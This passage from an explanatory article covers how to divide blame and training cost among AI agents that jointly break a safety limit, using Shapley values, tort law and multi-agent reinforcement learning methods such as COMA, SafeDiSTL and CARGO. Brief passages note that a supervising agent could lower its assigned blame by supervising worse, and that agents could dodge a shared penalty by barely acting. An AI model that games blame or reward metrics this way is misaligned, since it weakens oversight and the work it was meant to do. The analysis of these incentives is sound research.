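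It also breaks performance monotonicity, as must any other method that is efficient, symmetric and invariant. The proof uses a small game between two agents. We can picture them as maintenance agents who can each ignore a fault, patch it or repair it fully. The team earns 0 if both ignore the fault and 2 if at least one repairs it and neither patches it. If either patches it, the team earns 0.9, because a patch gets in the way of a full repair.

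Suppose both agents ignore the fault. The team loses 2, and either agent could have avoided the whole loss, so by symmetry and efficiency each bears blame of 1. Now suppose the first agent applies a patch while the second does nothing. The team earns 0.9, so the loss falls to 1.1. But the second agent can no longer improve the result, so by invariance it bears no blame. By efficiency, the first agent must then bear all 1.1, which is more than it bore when it ignored the fault, even though it did better.

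The patch reduced the loss, but its larger effect was to make the other agent's inaction irrelevant. This could easily happen with AI agents, for example when one takes a cautious step that leaves the others with nothing useful to do.

Marginal contribution avoids the problem, since the first agent's blame falls from 2 to 1.1. But when both agents ignore the fault, it assigns 2 to each, although the total loss is 2. Under average participation, the first agent's blame falls from 1 to about 0.73, and a third of the remaining loss is left unassigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that under average participation, an agent's blame never rises when the agent improves, as long as the same agents remain pivotal.

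All these conditions concern outcomes, and Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge the objection that they ignore whether anyone broke a rule. In their example, one driver runs a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash that follows, while a second driver obeys the law but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A method based on outcomes puts more blame on the second driver. If the baseline were instead obeying the traffic rules, neither driver would bear any blame, because the second driver already obeyed them and stopping at the sign would not have prevented the crash.

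### Two experiments

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the incentive problem in a simulated grid of 64 cells, where two agents control a single vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding dangerous cells. One agent steers but sometimes treats dangerous cells as safe. The other can override it for a small penalty, and decides when to do so using a model of how often its partner makes mistakes. The researchers varied the model's accuracy.

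The overriding agent does best for the team when its model is correct, so a method that rewards good performance should blame it least in that case. Marginal contribution and average participation did, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, did not. Under the latter two, an agent that supervises another could therefore lower its blame by supervising less well. The experiment covers only one small environment, but the theorem shows that such cases exist, and the experiment shows that one can arise in a fairly ordinary arrangement.

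The second experiment tested agents that have to coordinate. Four agents move through a graph with an upper and a lower level. The team gains a point at each step if enough agents are on the lower level and loses one otherwise. In successive versions, at least one, two, three or all four agents had to be there. Because the agents had different weights, not every pair or trio was enough. Every agent always chose the upper level, so the team always failed.

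When any one of the four agents could have prevented the loss alone, marginal contribution assigned the whole loss to each of them. When at least two were needed, it assigned nothing to anyone, because no agent could have helped alone. In that case, max-efficient rationality also assigned nothing, and the Banzhaf index assigned more than the total loss. The Shapley value assigned exactly the total loss in every case. Average participation never assigned more than the total loss, but it assigned less as more agents had to act together. By its formula, the sum of the shares falls from the whole loss when any one agent is enough to a fifteenth of it when all four are needed.

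This is a serious weakness for shared safety constraints. Under the allotment baseline, the outage is a case where all the agents have to change, and average participation then assigns only 17 of the 120. Because agents receive the least blame when they most need to coordinate, the method would do little to make them coordinate.

### When the investigator is unsure

The formulas so far assume that the investigator knows each agent's policy, or how it behaves. In practice the investigator has to estimate the policies from logs, and a wrong estimate can put too much blame on an agent. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose a condition called Blackstone consistency, under which no agent may receive more blame than it would if every agent's policy were fully known. The name comes from the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for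 one innocent person to suffer.

To meet this condition, they assign each agent the lowest amount of blame it would bear under any set of policies that fits the evidence. Suppose a gap in the log leaves it unclear whether A sent 5 or 6 requests, and the baseline is to send nothing. If A sent 6, the Shapley shares are 80 for A and 20 each for B and C. If A sent 5, the shares are 40 each. The lowest amounts are 40 for A and 20 each for B and C, which leaves 40 of the 120 unassigned.

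An agent can be blamed too much even when the total is right. If the investigator assumes that A sent 5 requests when it sent 6, the shares still add up to 120, but B and C each get 20 too much. In the experiments, using a single best estimate typically blamed agents too much, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. A method that only kept the total from being too high could still assign too much blame to an individual agent.

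The drawback of Blackstone consistency is that less blame is assigned as uncertainty grows. In the experiments, the cautious versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame at all even when the possible errors were fairly small. Average participation stayed closest to its full-information result, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. The cautious Shapley calculation took about 92 seconds for the four-agent graph, compared with about 2 seconds for the ordinary calculation.

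Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that assigning too little blame can encourage bad behaviour. An operator can also widen the range of policies that fit the evidence by keeping poor logs, which under this rule can lower its agent's blame but never raise it. Blackstone's principle was meant for criminal defendants, who usually don't control how much evidence exists.

### Replaying a crash

In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply the Shapley value to a single recorded accident between vehicles. Their "degree of responsibility" differs from the measure Chockler and Halpern defined. The record covers what each vehicle did but not what it would have done in other circumstances, so they construct hypothetical versions of the record, or counterfactual worlds.

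For each moment t and each group of agents, the replay starts from the situation recorded at t. At that moment the members of the group take the safest actions available, while the others do what they actually did. From then on, everyone follows the policy that makes an accident least likely. Niu and colleagues calculate the probability of an accident in each replay and add up these probabilities over all moments. The Shapley value gives the amount by which each agent's safe behaviour would have lowered this sum. They scale the results so that the agents' degrees add up to 1.

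They tried this on three types of crash from the US road safety agency's records, which they reconstructed in a driving simulator.

- One car hits a pedestrian while another drives beside it. The first car's degree is 1 and the other's is 0.
- A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, while a third vehicle drives on safely. The car and the motorcycle each have degree 0.5, and the third vehicle has 0.
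- A car leaving a petrol station merges into the path of a truck. The car's degree is 1 and the truck's is 0.

These results seem reasonable, but they depend on which actions the model makes available. The motorcycle shares responsibility because it could have stopped. The truck bears none because the model only allows it to keep driving. If it could have braked, it would probably have shared responsibility too. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the law and road conventions, which might well put most of the fault on the driver making the U-turn. They also don't cover pile-ups, in which one collision leads to another.

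Early mistakes also count for little in the replays. Because everyone in a replay behaves perfectly after moment t, an error counts only if perfect behaviour afterwards could not have made up for it. In the three crashes, vehicles always moved exactly as intended, so only the last moment at which the crash could still have been avoided affects the result. A driver who had been going too fast for a minute would get no blame for that if there was still time to stop.

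Scaling the degrees to add up to 1 can exaggerate a small contribution. If only one agent could have lowered the risk, and only from 100% to 99%, its scaled degree is still 1. Mu and Najib would give it 0.01, because they assign only the avoidable part of the risk.

The number of groups doubles with each extra agent, so Niu and colleagues suggest a shortcut. They first look for agents that could have lowered the risk noticeably while the others acted as recorded, then calculate degrees only for those agents. This is fast but fails when a harm is overdetermined. For example, neither planner in the factory could have lowered the risk alone, so the shortcut would exclude both.

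### Shapley values in tort law

Courts also have to divide a loss among several wrongdoers. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, proposed doing this with cooperative game theory, starting from the harm that each group of wrongdoers would have caused without the others. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, call a division unobjectionable if every group pays at least the harm it would have caused alone and no more than the harm its participation added. Game theorists call the set of such divisions the core.

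They concentrate on sequences in which each wrongdoer makes the previous harm worse. Suppose the first adds harm d₁, the second d₂ and the third d₃, and the later harms could not have happened without the earlier ones. The Shapley value divides each new harm equally among everyone who had acted by then:

first: d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3

second: d₂/2 + d₃/3

third: d₃/3.

If three agents in a chain add harms of 20, 40 and 60, and each harm is divided equally among the agents necessary for it, they pay 60, 40 and 20. The last agent added the most damage but pays the least, because the other two were also necessary for that damage. A court can depart from equal division by giving the wrongdoers different weights, for instance when one was more careless.

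Ferey and Dehez show that an English case follows this pattern. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from polio, fell on the badly maintained forecourt of her employer, Barclays Bank. The hospital that treated her then negligently advised an amputation. The bank paid her £165,953 and sought part of it back from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the first amount and 25% of the second, which comes to £81,947, and the trust for the remaining £84,006. With equal weights, the bank would have borne £109,949.

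This is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem, because in a sequence like this every unobjectionable division corresponds to some choice of weights. Any ruling that made the bank pay for the fall and some part of the amputation would have fitted the model just as well. The court based the 25% on its view of how negligent each party had been, which is an input to the formula.

The theory also has trouble with other kinds of joint harm. In the request example with "send nothing" as the baseline, the service would have failed even without B, and even without C, so neither added any harm. The only unobjectionable division therefore charges A the full 120, not the Shapley shares of 80, 20 and 20. In the factory, each planner alone would have caused the whole harm, so each would have to pay for all of it, which no division of a single loss allows. Ferey and Dehez set overdetermined cases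 aside.

They also concede that fair shares may not give people the best incentives to take care. When two wrongdoers act in sequence, the best incentives may require the first to pay d₁ + d₂ and the second to pay d₂, which together exceed the victim's loss. They suggest choosing, among the unobjectionable divisions, the one with the best incentives.

Another objection is that the calculation requires too much information. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter, 2022) proposes using the Shapley value to divide compensation among companies that illegally fixed prices, because European law bases each company's share on its "relative responsibility" but does not specify how to measure it. The formula requires estimating what each customer would have paid if only some of the firms had joined the cartel, and ten firms can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. Napel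 and Welter reply that a court must already estimate one hypothetical market to set the damages, and that the models regulators use to assess mergers could be used to estimate the others.

They also explain why market shares, the counterpart of a split by use, are a poor substitute. If identical cement plants are spaced evenly around a lake that no boat can cross, a plant on the northern shore has little effect on prices in the south. It is therefore less responsible for a southern customer's loss than a nearby plant with the same market share. Blame may be easier to divide among software agents than among cement plants, since an investigator can sometimes rerun the agents with one of them switched off.

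### Work since 2025

Recent work has mostly kept the Shapley value and changed what it is applied to. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the collective behaviour of agents, compares the outcomes when different groups of agents are active. It makes the calculation practical by taking a random sample of groups instead of going through every one. The shares are therefore estimates, and two agents that contributed equally may receive different shares by chance.

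*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the risk of an extreme event among individual actions instead of agents. Each agent's action at each step gets its own Shapley value, measured against a safe baseline. This can change the agents' totals a great deal. If we treat each of the 16 requests as a separate action and use "send nothing" as the baseline, the requests are interchangeable, so each is assigned 7.5. A's share is then 45 and B's and C's are 37.5 each, the same as in a split by use. If each agent's first three requests are allowed, the blame is divided among only the seven excess requests, and the shares are about 51, 34 and 34. Dividing blame by action also removes the advantage of splitting one agent into two, because the number of requests stays the same.

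The shares also depend on how one describes the harm. Mu and Najib state that an agent's degree of responsibility cannot fall when the outcome is defined more broadly, as long as that outcome is avoidable. The request example contradicts this. All three agents were needed for the service to receive more than 15 requests, so each has a degree of 1/3 for that outcome. The outcome of more than 10 requests is broader, since it includes every total above 15, but B's degree for it is only 1/6. Mu and Najib's proof assumes that every agent's Shapley value rises when the values of all groups rise or stay the same. Here, A can exceed the lower limit with either B or C, which raises A's share and lowers the other two. By this measure, B was therefore less responsible for the outage than for the total going above 15, although the same requests caused both at the same moment.

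## How do agents in training learn which of them broke a shared limit?

The formulas for dividing blame apply after something has gone wrong, but engineers face the same problem at every one of millions of simulated steps while they train the agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that turned out better than expected. If the only feedback is one number for the whole team, each agent has to learn from that number whether its action helped. Working out how much each agent's action contributed to the team's reward or cost is called credit assignment.

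A team cost is a poor training signal partly because it is noisy. Suppose agents A, B and C each vary their requests randomly and independently, with equal variance, and the cost is the total number of requests above 10. As long as the total stays above 10, only a third of the variance in the cost comes from A's choices. With 30 agents, the share would be a thirtieth. A may send two fewer requests and still see the cost rise because B and C happened to send more.

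Noise averages out over enough steps, but a large team needs a lot of them. According to *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026), standard methods need a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of agents, unless they can exploit which agents affect which rewards. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measures the noise in teams of language models. Estimating an agent's contribution by removing that agent gave a signal with 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. The less noisy signal did not improve training in the three-agent experiment, though, so noise may matter mainly in larger teams.

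A shared penalty also falls on agents that were doing the right thing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that two agents with a shared final reward get the same signal even when one of them harmed the result. In Zheng and colleagues' example, three robots carry a load towards an obstacle. Equal penalties make all three change course, their corrections conflict, and the load gets stuck. In theory, each robot could learn from enough data which of its own actions lowered the penalty. But a robot can also lower the penalty by hardly pushing at all, and if all three learn that first, the team stays safe but never delivers anything.

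### Comparing each agent with an alternative

The classic remedy is the difference reward, which compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action:

Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, (a₋ᵢ, a⁰ᵢ)).

Here, s is the situation, a is the list of all the agents' actions, a₋ᵢ is that list without agent i's action, and a⁰ᵢ is agent i's default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) explain in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that any action by agent i that raises Dᵢ also raises the team's reward, because the second term doesn't depend on what agent i does.

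The same comparison works for requests over a limit. With 16 requests and a limit of 10, the team is 6 over. If A had sent nothing, the team would have been 0 over, so A's difference is 6. B's and C's are 5 each. If the default is each agent's allotment of 3 instead of zero, the differences are 3, 2 and 2. The differences don't add up to 6 in either case, but a training signal only has to move each agent's behavior in the right direction.

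The default action serves as a baseline, so it has the same problem with overdetermination. If the cost is all-or-nothing and the default is the allotment, all three differences are 0, as the marginal contributions were, so the agents learn nothing from the outage.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* reports an early test in which each simulated agent chose a night of the week to visit the same bar. Agents that learned from the team's reward eventually found the best pattern of attendance, but noise in that reward became a problem as the number of agents grew. The noise affected a signal based on differences much less.

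Difference rewards usually require an extra simulation for each agent, and someone has to choose the default action. Foerster and colleagues avoid both with a method called COMA. During training, a neural network called a critic sees the whole situation and everyone's actions, and learns to predict the team's total future reward, Q. Each agent then learns from

Advᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)).

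The sum runs over every action a′ᵢ available to agent i, with each term weighted by πᵢ(a′ᵢ), the probability that the agent's current policy would choose that action. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as computing the difference reward from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment.

In effect, COMA compares an agent's action with the agent's own average behaviour. Suppose A's policy is to send 6 requests half the time and 3 the other half, while B and C send 5 each. The cost for this step alone is 6 if A sends 6 and 3 if it sends 3, an average of 4.5. Sending 6 therefore produces a cost 1.5 above the average. If A always sent 6, the difference would be 0. This does little harm in training as long as A keeps trying other actions, but it means the signal can't measure blame.

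Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit was an agent with a limited view. COMA did significantly better than similar methods without the counterfactual comparison, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that could see everything. For teams of language models, *The Trace Is the State* (2026) argues that a critic may be unnecessary. When the record of messages contains everything that determines what happens next, one can change a message and rerun the team from that point.

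### Constraints without attribution

COMA assigns credit for rewards, but the first well-known methods for training several agents under safety constraints didn't assign credit for costs, because each cost already belonged to an individual agent. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives every agent its own cost functions and a limit for each. These functions depend on the situation and on that agent's own action. For example, a car that runs a red light incurs the cost itself, although the traffic jam it creates may raise other cars' costs later.

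Gu and colleagues' first algorithm, MACPO, updates the agents one at a time in random order. Each agent accounts for the changes made before its turn and looks for a small change to its own policy that raises the team's reward and keeps its own predicted costs within their limits. The second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, replaces the hard limits with multipliers. Gu and colleagues tested both on simulated robots whose body parts were separate agents and had to stay out of danger zones. Over five training runs with different random starting points, both algorithms quickly brought the costs down to about zero, while three methods without constraints kept violating the limits. HAPPO, one of the three, got at least as much reward as the safe methods on every task.

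An engineer can apply these algorithms to a shared constraint by giving every agent the same team cost, but then the agents are again learning from a common signal. Cao and colleagues observe that such methods enforce a shared cost without settling which agents should bear it. Zheng and colleagues mention two partial exceptions from 2023. IsCPO passes information about a shared cost from one agent's update to the next. A method by Ling and colleagues does assign credit for constraints, but it relies on large populations in which only the number of agents in each state matters, not their identities.

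### Dividing a violation by influence

SafeDiSTL, which Zheng and colleagues published in October 2026, divides the cost of a joint violation among the agents at each step. The engineer first writes the constraint in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that extend over time, such as "the load always keeps clear of the obstacle". Each run then has a margin of safety, called robustness or ρ, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it didn't. For an "always" requirement, ρ is the smallest margin during the run. If the load came 6 mm too close at its worst, ρ is −6 and the run's cost is 6.

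The method then places this cost in time, by counting it only when the worst violation so far grows:

Δcₜ = max(0, vₜ − mₜ₋₁).

Here vₜ is the violation just after step t, and mₜ₋₁ is the worst violation before that. The increments add up to the worst violation of the whole run. A load that stays 6 mm too close for a minute therefore counts the same as one that is 6 mm too close for an instant.

To divide each increment, SafeDiSTL needs a simulator with differentiable dynamics, meaning that one can calculate how a tiny change in any action would alter everything that follows. The sensitivity of the margin to agent i's action at step t is

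zᵢₜ = ‖ ∂(−ρ) / ∂aᵢₜ ‖,

with all the other recorded actions held fixed. Zheng and colleagues use a smoothed version of ρ here, because the exact one can depend on a single moment and a single obstacle. The weights and the attributed costs are

wᵢₜ = zᵢₜ / Σⱼ zⱼₜ  and  c̃ᵢₜ = N × Δcₜ × wᵢₜ,

where N is the number of agents. If all the sensitivities are zero, the agents get equal weights.

Suppose the load has been at most 2 mm too close, and this step brings it to 5 mm, so Δcₜ is 3. The three robots' sensitivities are 6, 3 and 1, which makes their weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first robot's attributed cost is 3 × 3 × 0.6 = 5.4, and the others' are 2.7 and 0.9. Equal shares would have given each robot a cost of 3. The average is 3 either way because the weights always add up to 1, so the division preserves the team's total at every step. If the load then moves back to 4 mm, no robot incurs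 any cost, and if it later reaches 6 mm, Δcₜ is 1. Over the run, the increments are 2, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to the worst violation of 6.

The attributed costs only affect how each agent changes its policy. The multiplier, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward, still depends on the undivided cost, so no agent can loosen the constraint by shifting its share to a teammate. The multiplier rises when the average cost of recent runs exceeds the budget and falls when the average is below it.

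The weights measure how much a small change in an action would matter, not how much harm the action did. In the request example, one request more or less from any agent changes the total by one, so A, B and C would get equal weights even though A sent the most. A fourth agent that sent nothing would also get the same weight, which violates the invariance condition. The weights also don't distinguish a robot pushing the load into the obstacle from one pushing it away, a limitation Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. This limitation probably matters less in training than it would in court, because an agent with a large weight gets a strong signal when it can change the outcome, and it can learn by trial and error which way to adjust its action.

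Early mistakes are harder to attribute to the right agent. Suppose robot 1 steers the load off course at step 40 and the violation grows at step 60. The weights at step 60 depend on how much each robot's action at that step matters, so if robot 2 has the most influence then, it bears most of the cost of robot 1's mistake. Each agent learns to connect later costs with its earlier actions, but only the costs attributed to it. Zheng and colleagues concede more generally that preserving the total cost doesn't make the training signal an unbiased estimate of the original one.

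### Loads, formations and traffic

Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDiSTL on three simulated tasks, running every method with six seeds. In the first, three agents push a package to a goal past one, two or three obstacles. In the second, four agents pass through two barriers and must stay close enough to keep a communication network connected. In the third, six city districts control how many vehicles they let into a shared centre, which becomes congested above about 8,786 vehicles.

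Besides MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the comparison includes MAPPO, which ignores the constraint, and a version of SafeDiSTL that counts cost the same way but divides it equally among the agents. For the first two tasks, the table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal without a violation. The traffic figures are percentages of MAPPO's results.

| Task | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Equal shares | SafeDiSTL |
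|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package, one obstacle | 8.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 35.6 |
| Package, two obstacles | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Package, three obstacles | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Navigation | 0.8 | 4.4 | 32.8 | 2.6 | 43.9 |
| Traffic: completed trips | 100 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 78.6 | 71.4 |
| Traffic: time above the limit | 100 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

SafeDiSTL beats MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on safe success and completed trips, but attribution may not be the whole reason. Those two baselines train a separate policy for each agent and count violations at every step, while SafeDiSTL trains one policy for all the agents and counts a violation only when it is worse than any so far. The version with equal shares is a fairer comparison. With one obstacle, it kept the package clear in 74% of runs but delivered it in only 0.5%, a result much like the deadlock that Zheng and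 colleagues describe. Updating the multiplier differently raised its safe success from 0.2% to 5.6%, still far below SafeDiSTL's 35.6%.

In the traffic task, equal shares did slightly better than attribution, with 78.6% as many trips as MAPPO compared with 71.4%. Both methods spent almost no time above the limit. So the gain over the older methods in this task must come from something other than attribution. Perhaps the vehicles' contributions differ less when each vehicle adds one to the same total.

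With three obstacles, attribution made the team less safe. SafeDiSTL kept the package clear of them in 17% of runs, compared with 62% for equal shares. The equal-shares team never delivered the package, but it would still be preferable if the obstacles were people.

Zheng and colleagues note that gradients may be hard to obtain when there is much physical contact. An engineer can instead estimate them by changing each action slightly and rerunning the simulation, but this takes many more runs. The weights also depend on the units the engineer uses for each action. If A's action were counted in batches of ten requests instead of single requests, a change of one unit would move the total ten times as far, so A's sensitivity would be ten times as large. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real robots.

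### Dividing by avoidable risk

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) counts only the risk that an agent could have avoided. It trains self-driving cars to merge from a ramp onto a main road that human drivers also use. For each action a car could take, a model generates eight possible five-step futures for that car and the other self-driving cars it may influence. A second model predicts the safety cost of each future, which depends on collisions and on how close the cars come to colliding. The tail risk R of an action is the average safety cost of its two worst futures.

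The tail risk is then compared with that of a safe reference policy, which starts from the car's current policy π and favours actions with less risk:

π*(a) = π(a) exp(−βR(a)) / Σ π(a′) exp(−βR(a′)).

The sum covers all the actions a′ open to the car, and β, which is 1 in the experiments, sets how strongly the reference policy avoids risk. A car's responsibility at one step is the tail risk of its action minus the average tail risk under π*, or zero if the difference is negative. Teng and colleagues calculate this for each affected car, weight it by the estimated influence, and average it over the run. A car can't offset the danger it creates for one neighbour by making another safer.

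Suppose a car can speed up, with a tail risk of 3, or slow down, with a tail risk of 1, and affects only itself. If it currently does each half the time, the reference policy speeds up 12% of the time and has an average risk of 1.24. Speeding up therefore carries a responsibility of 1.76 (3 − 1.24), and slowing down carries none. If the car instead speeds up 90% of the time, the reference policy speeds up 55% of the time, its average risk is 2.10, and the responsibility for speeding up falls to 0.90. The car is assigned less responsibility for the same action when it speeds up habitually, because the reference policy is partly based on the car's current policy.

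When a planned update would leave too little safety margin, the algorithm searches for a correction that requires a larger cut in predicted risk from the more responsible cars. With the settings used in the experiments, a car with a responsibility of 1 has to cut its predicted risk by 1 unit, and no car has to cut its risk by more than 2. The algorithm lowers the requirement if the car couldn't meet it in a single update.

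Teng and colleagues compared CARGO with seven other methods in a driving simulator, using three seeds of 100 test runs at each traffic density. A run succeeds if every car on the ramp merges and nobody crashes. Each cell below gives, in order, the best result among the seven methods, the result for a version of CARGO that assigns equal responsibility to all cars, and the result for CARGO itself.

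| Traffic | Success (%) | Runs with a crash (%) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 83.3, 59.3, 88.0 | 2.3, 7.0, 2.0 | 24.8, 16.2, 24.9 |
| Medium | 48.3, 49.7, 50.7 | 5.7, 5.3, 2.7 | 23.8, 16.7, 22.8 |
| High | 18.7, 13.0, 31.0 | 10.7, 6.7, 4.7 | 21.8, 13.9, 22.0 |

Teng and colleagues report that success in heavy traffic improved by 66%, from 18.7% to 31.0%. Almost two thirds of CARGO's runs in heavy traffic ended with neither a crash nor a complete merge. In light traffic, CARGO had one fewer crash per 300 runs than the best baseline. The clearest effect of equal responsibility is that all the cars drive 6 to 9 metres per second slower. This fits the package experiment, where equal penalties also made agents timid.

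CARGO also rewards cars for helping one another, and in heavy traffic this reward mattered more than how responsibility was assigned. Success fell to 2.3% without the reward, compared with 13.0% when responsibility was split equally. CARGO's estimates of influence are not very reliable. In a test with three cars whose true influences were known, the first car had no direct influence on the third, but CARGO found one 68% of the time when the real influences were weak. Such a mistake could make a car responsible for danger it didn't create.

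### Influence, avoidable risk and broken rules

The two methods can disagree completely about the same event. If a car is already braking as hard as it can and is still sliding towards another car, a small change in its braking would change how badly they collide, so SafeDiSTL would give it a large weight. CARGO would give it no responsibility, because it had no safer action available. In the overdetermined case of the two factory planners, SafeDiSTL would measure no sensitivity to either order and divide the cost equally, whereas CARGO would assign no responsibility to either planner if its model predicted that the other's order would go ahead.

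CARGO also gives every car its own safety cost and limit instead of dividing a shared cost. Its responsibility scores don't add up to a fixed total and, like the degrees that Mu and Najib define, leave unavoidable risk unassigned. Leaving it unassigned seems fairer to individual agents, but it can leave a team with a violation that no agent learns to prevent. SafeDiSTL always assigns the whole cost, sometimes to agents that did nothing wrong.

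Neither method takes into account who broke a rule. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, uses rules to assign fault when it scores collisions. A stationary car is not at fault, but a car that drives into a vehicle ahead is. In a sideways collision, a car is at fault only if it was changing lanes. Contact with a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user is always the car's fault. These rules are easy to check and need no model of what would have happened otherwise, but someone has to write them for each kind of accident.

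There is little other recent work on attributing costs, as most new methods still assign credit for rewards. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* suggests giving each agent a cost equal to how much it raises the whole system's risk, which would be a difference reward for risk. *TRACER* (2026) attributes penalties among the tools of a single language-model agent when the agent has kept too little of what the tools returned. It splits one penalty equally among the active tools and adds a second signal, based on how much lower the predicted cost would have been if the agent had kept a given tool's output in full. The equal split is a fallback in case the predictions are poor. SafeDiSTL uses a similar fallback only when it finds no influence at all.

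*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) divides the reward by Shapley values when a team of language models succeeds. When the team fails, there is no reward to divide, so the method searches for the first message that turned the run from on track to failed, and trains the agent that sent it to prefer a better message. This works well for a chain with one clear error, but less well for a total that builds up, because the agent blamed depends on the order of the requests. If A's 6 requests arrive first and B's 5 follow, B's last request breaks the limit. If B's and C's requests arrive first, A's first request does.

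Another approach is to divide the constraint among the agents before they act. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a shared safety requirement into local obligations and blocks any action that would violate them, both during and after training. In its simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. Requiring the first agent to choose 0 makes the pair safe and leaves the second free to choose either. Requiring the second agent to choose 0 would work just as well, so someone still has to decide which agent to restrict.

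## Who should give way when any of several agents could?

When any of several agents could prevent a joint violation, it often makes sense for the one that loses least by doing so to give way, whether or not it caused the danger. Law and economics calls such a party the least-cost avoider. In the request example, that was C, whose backup could have waited until night. Agents often have to apply a rule about giving way within a fraction of a second, without being able to discuss it.

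### Splitting a swerve

Robots that might collide often split the work of avoiding each other equally. In optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, each robot works out which relative velocities would lead to a collision within a set time, and how much their current relative velocity must change to avoid them. As *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014) explains, each robot then makes at least half of that change by adjusting its own velocity.

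If two robots on a collision course each make the whole change needed to avoid the other, both swerve too far, find the way clear, turn back towards their goals and are on a collision course again. *NH-TTC* (2019) avoids this oscillation by moving each robot only halfway from its current control to the newly calculated one. If the other party does nothing, the robot still reaches a safe course after a few steps.

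*Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) points out that an equal split assumes the robots are equally manoeuvrable. Its method bases each robot's share on how well it can manoeuvre, then caps that share at what the robot can physically do. If two robots must change their velocities by a total of 1 metre per second and one can manage only 0.3, the other has to make up the remaining 0.7.

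In a crowd of robots, it can be simpler to make one robot in each pair responsible for avoiding the other. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) chooses these assignments centrally to minimise an upper bound on the robots' total deviation from their planned actions. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) lets neighbouring robots settle the assignments by auction. Each robot then has fewer constraints to check.

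### Shares learned from human drivers

A driver usually has more responsibility for avoiding the car in front than the car behind. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, use control barrier functions to learn from data how drivers divide this responsibility. A barrier function h measures the margin of safety, such as the distance between two cars beyond the required minimum. The cars stay safe if h never shrinks faster than a rate α(h), which falls to zero as h does.

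Suppose the margin h is 4 metres and α(h) is half of h per second, so the margin may shrink by at most 2 metres per second. If the cars control their speeds directly, an equal split gives each an allowance of 1 metre per second. Cosner and colleagues subtract a number γ from each car's allowance. With γ at 0.4 for the car behind and −0.4 for the car in front, the allowances are 0.6 and 1.4 metres per second. The margin is safe as long as the γ values add up to zero or more and every car keeps to its allowance.

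They trained a neural network on driving in Boston to predict γ from the cars' positions and the road layout, then used it to correct a deliberately reckless simulated driver in 120 10-second scenarios. The safety violation rate was 0.83% with both the learned shares and a rule that assumed the worst of every other driver, compared with 2.5% with an equal split. If these are percentages of scenarios, that is one violation against three, which is too few to show much. Under the worst-case rule, the car covered about 6% less distance than with the learned shares and left the road more often. Real drivers broke the worst-case rule in 44% of the validation data, so following it would take far more caution than people show.

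Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as willingness to deviate from what one wanted to do. The agents choose the actions u that minimise

Σ γᵢ ‖uᵢ − uᵢᵈᵉˢ‖²

while satisfying the barrier condition, where uᵢᵈᵉˢ is the action agent i would have preferred. Here, a larger γ means less responsibility, because it makes deviating more costly. The method searches for the values of γ that best reproduce what people did. In recordings of pairs of drivers swapping lanes in a simulator, it found that slower cars gave way to faster ones. When the cars started side by side at the same speed, sometimes one went first and sometimes the other, and the method could only conclude that both were equally responsible. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent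 Interactions*, therefore predict a probability distribution over allocations instead of a single one.

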